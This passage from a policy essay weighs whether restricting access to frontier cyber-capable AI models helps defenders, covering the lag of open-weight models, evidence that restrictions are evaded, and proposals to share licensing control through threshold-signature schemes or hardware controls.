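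A short lag can still mean a large gap in ability when closed models improve quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. These estimates leave out models that laboratories haven't announced, so the gap to the best model in existence is larger.

Because of this lag, a usage limit on today's best model might prevent a particular harm for three to seven months. After that, anyone who can rent enough accelerators can do the same thing with an open-weight model that has no limit. For example, Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

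Licensed chips would be an exception because they would also limit open models. But they would take years to develop and spread, while open models lag behind closed ones by months.

### The case that restriction buys time

A lag of a few months can still be useful if defenders get the model first. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations that received Anthropic's restricted cyber model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An open model with similar abilities, GLM-5.3, arrived about five months later. AISI also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

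The restriction didn't have to be perfect or permanent to achieve this. It also limited who could use the model and didn't need to keep the number of runs small. Defenders searching for thousands of flaws presumably wanted as many runs as they could get.

Events since then are harder to interpret. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates in September, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in attacks. That could mean defenders' head start ended when expected, as open models caught up.

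But the weaknesses that attackers exploited in the autumn weren't new. Martin reports that, according to the NCSC, good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Finding 10,000 unknown flaws doesn't protect an organisation that has left an old password exposed. Even for unknown flaws, the head start helps only after people install the fix. Lee's Firefox attacks relied on fixes that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

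Attackers may also gain more than defenders from the same model. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An agent defending a hospital's network might mistakenly shut down something patients depend on, which an attacker doesn't have to worry about. If Chismon is right, equal access favours attackers, and a period when defenders have better access is more valuable than its length suggests.

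The extra time also has to be gained again with every new model. AISI said in the summer that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would match the leap in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By October, GLM-5.3 was only two points behind GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. Closed models had reached 171 by then, so defenders had a new gap to use and new abilities to prepare for.

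### The case that restriction makes things worse

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restriction moves risk around instead of reducing it, because people who can't get a model through a monitored service may turn to unofficial channels, foreign providers or their own machines, where nobody is watching.

Gomes has some evidence that this happens. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. DeepSeek published a highly capable open model in January 2025 despite severe restrictions on the hardware it could buy.

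These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions backfire. A rule that stops 80% of its targets may still be worth having, even if the other 20% continue in secret. Showing that the rule does net harm would require knowing how many people it deterred, and nobody counts them. The survey is particularly weak evidence because an employee who pastes a report into a banned chatbot is avoiding an office rule, not trying to hurt anyone.

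The argument is stronger on the burden for everyone else. According to figures Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer accelerators. For much of the world, a small open model on an ordinary server is the only alternative to sending data abroad. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and, even without a signal, get a diagnosis from a model on their phone. A scheme that requires regular contact with an owner would shut them out, though their model poses no danger that would justify it.

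Gomes supports some controls, but distinguishes restriction alone from restriction combined with affordable, monitored access, which would keep more people where someone can see misuse. Gomes prefers to let weights spread and put the controls in the hardware, using attestation, enclaves and chips like those in the flexHEG proposal. This would address the substitution problem, since a controlled chip would apply its rules to any model, but it relies on the least developed technology in this field.

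### Who holds the keys

More effective limits give more power to whoever sets them, and the same objection applies to licensed chips. The essay on containing dangerous AI with encryption suggests that concentrating control of a superintelligent system in one organisation might be as dangerous as a badly behaved AI.

Gomes cites an estimate that the United States already has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. If the same countries also held the keys to licensed models or chips, everyone else would depend on them for both computing power and permission to use those models or chips.

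One reply is that most limits are far weaker than this, because a customer whom Anthropic cuts off can go to OpenAI or download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Being able to switch models defeats a limit as a safety measure, but it also protects people from the owner's power. The objection therefore matters most for schemes that would be hardest to escape, such as an off-switch in every advanced chip.

Another reply, which the designers of licensed chips also make, is to share the keys. A threshold scheme divides a signing key among n parties so that any m of them can sign together and fewer than m can't. Anyone who wants to issue a licence dishonestly then has to win over or rob m parties. Blocking a licence takes n − m + 1 refusals, because that leaves too few willing signers. With five parties:

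| Signatures needed | Parties needed to issue a licence dishonestly | Refusals needed to block a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Three of five is an obvious compromise, although three allies among the five could then run the system as they liked.

Sharing control of a licence requires little computation, since the parties only need to sign a short message. Sharing control of the model, so that no party has the readable weights, would require running it under secure multi-party computation. The essay estimates that this would multiply the enormous overhead of homomorphic encryption by at least about 100.

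Shared keys also divide power only among the parties that hold them. A country without a share is no better off with five licensors than with one, unless the five disagree. Gomes therefore wants an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Such a body could give countries without advanced chips a say in the rules, but the countries that make the chips would first have to agree to give up some control.
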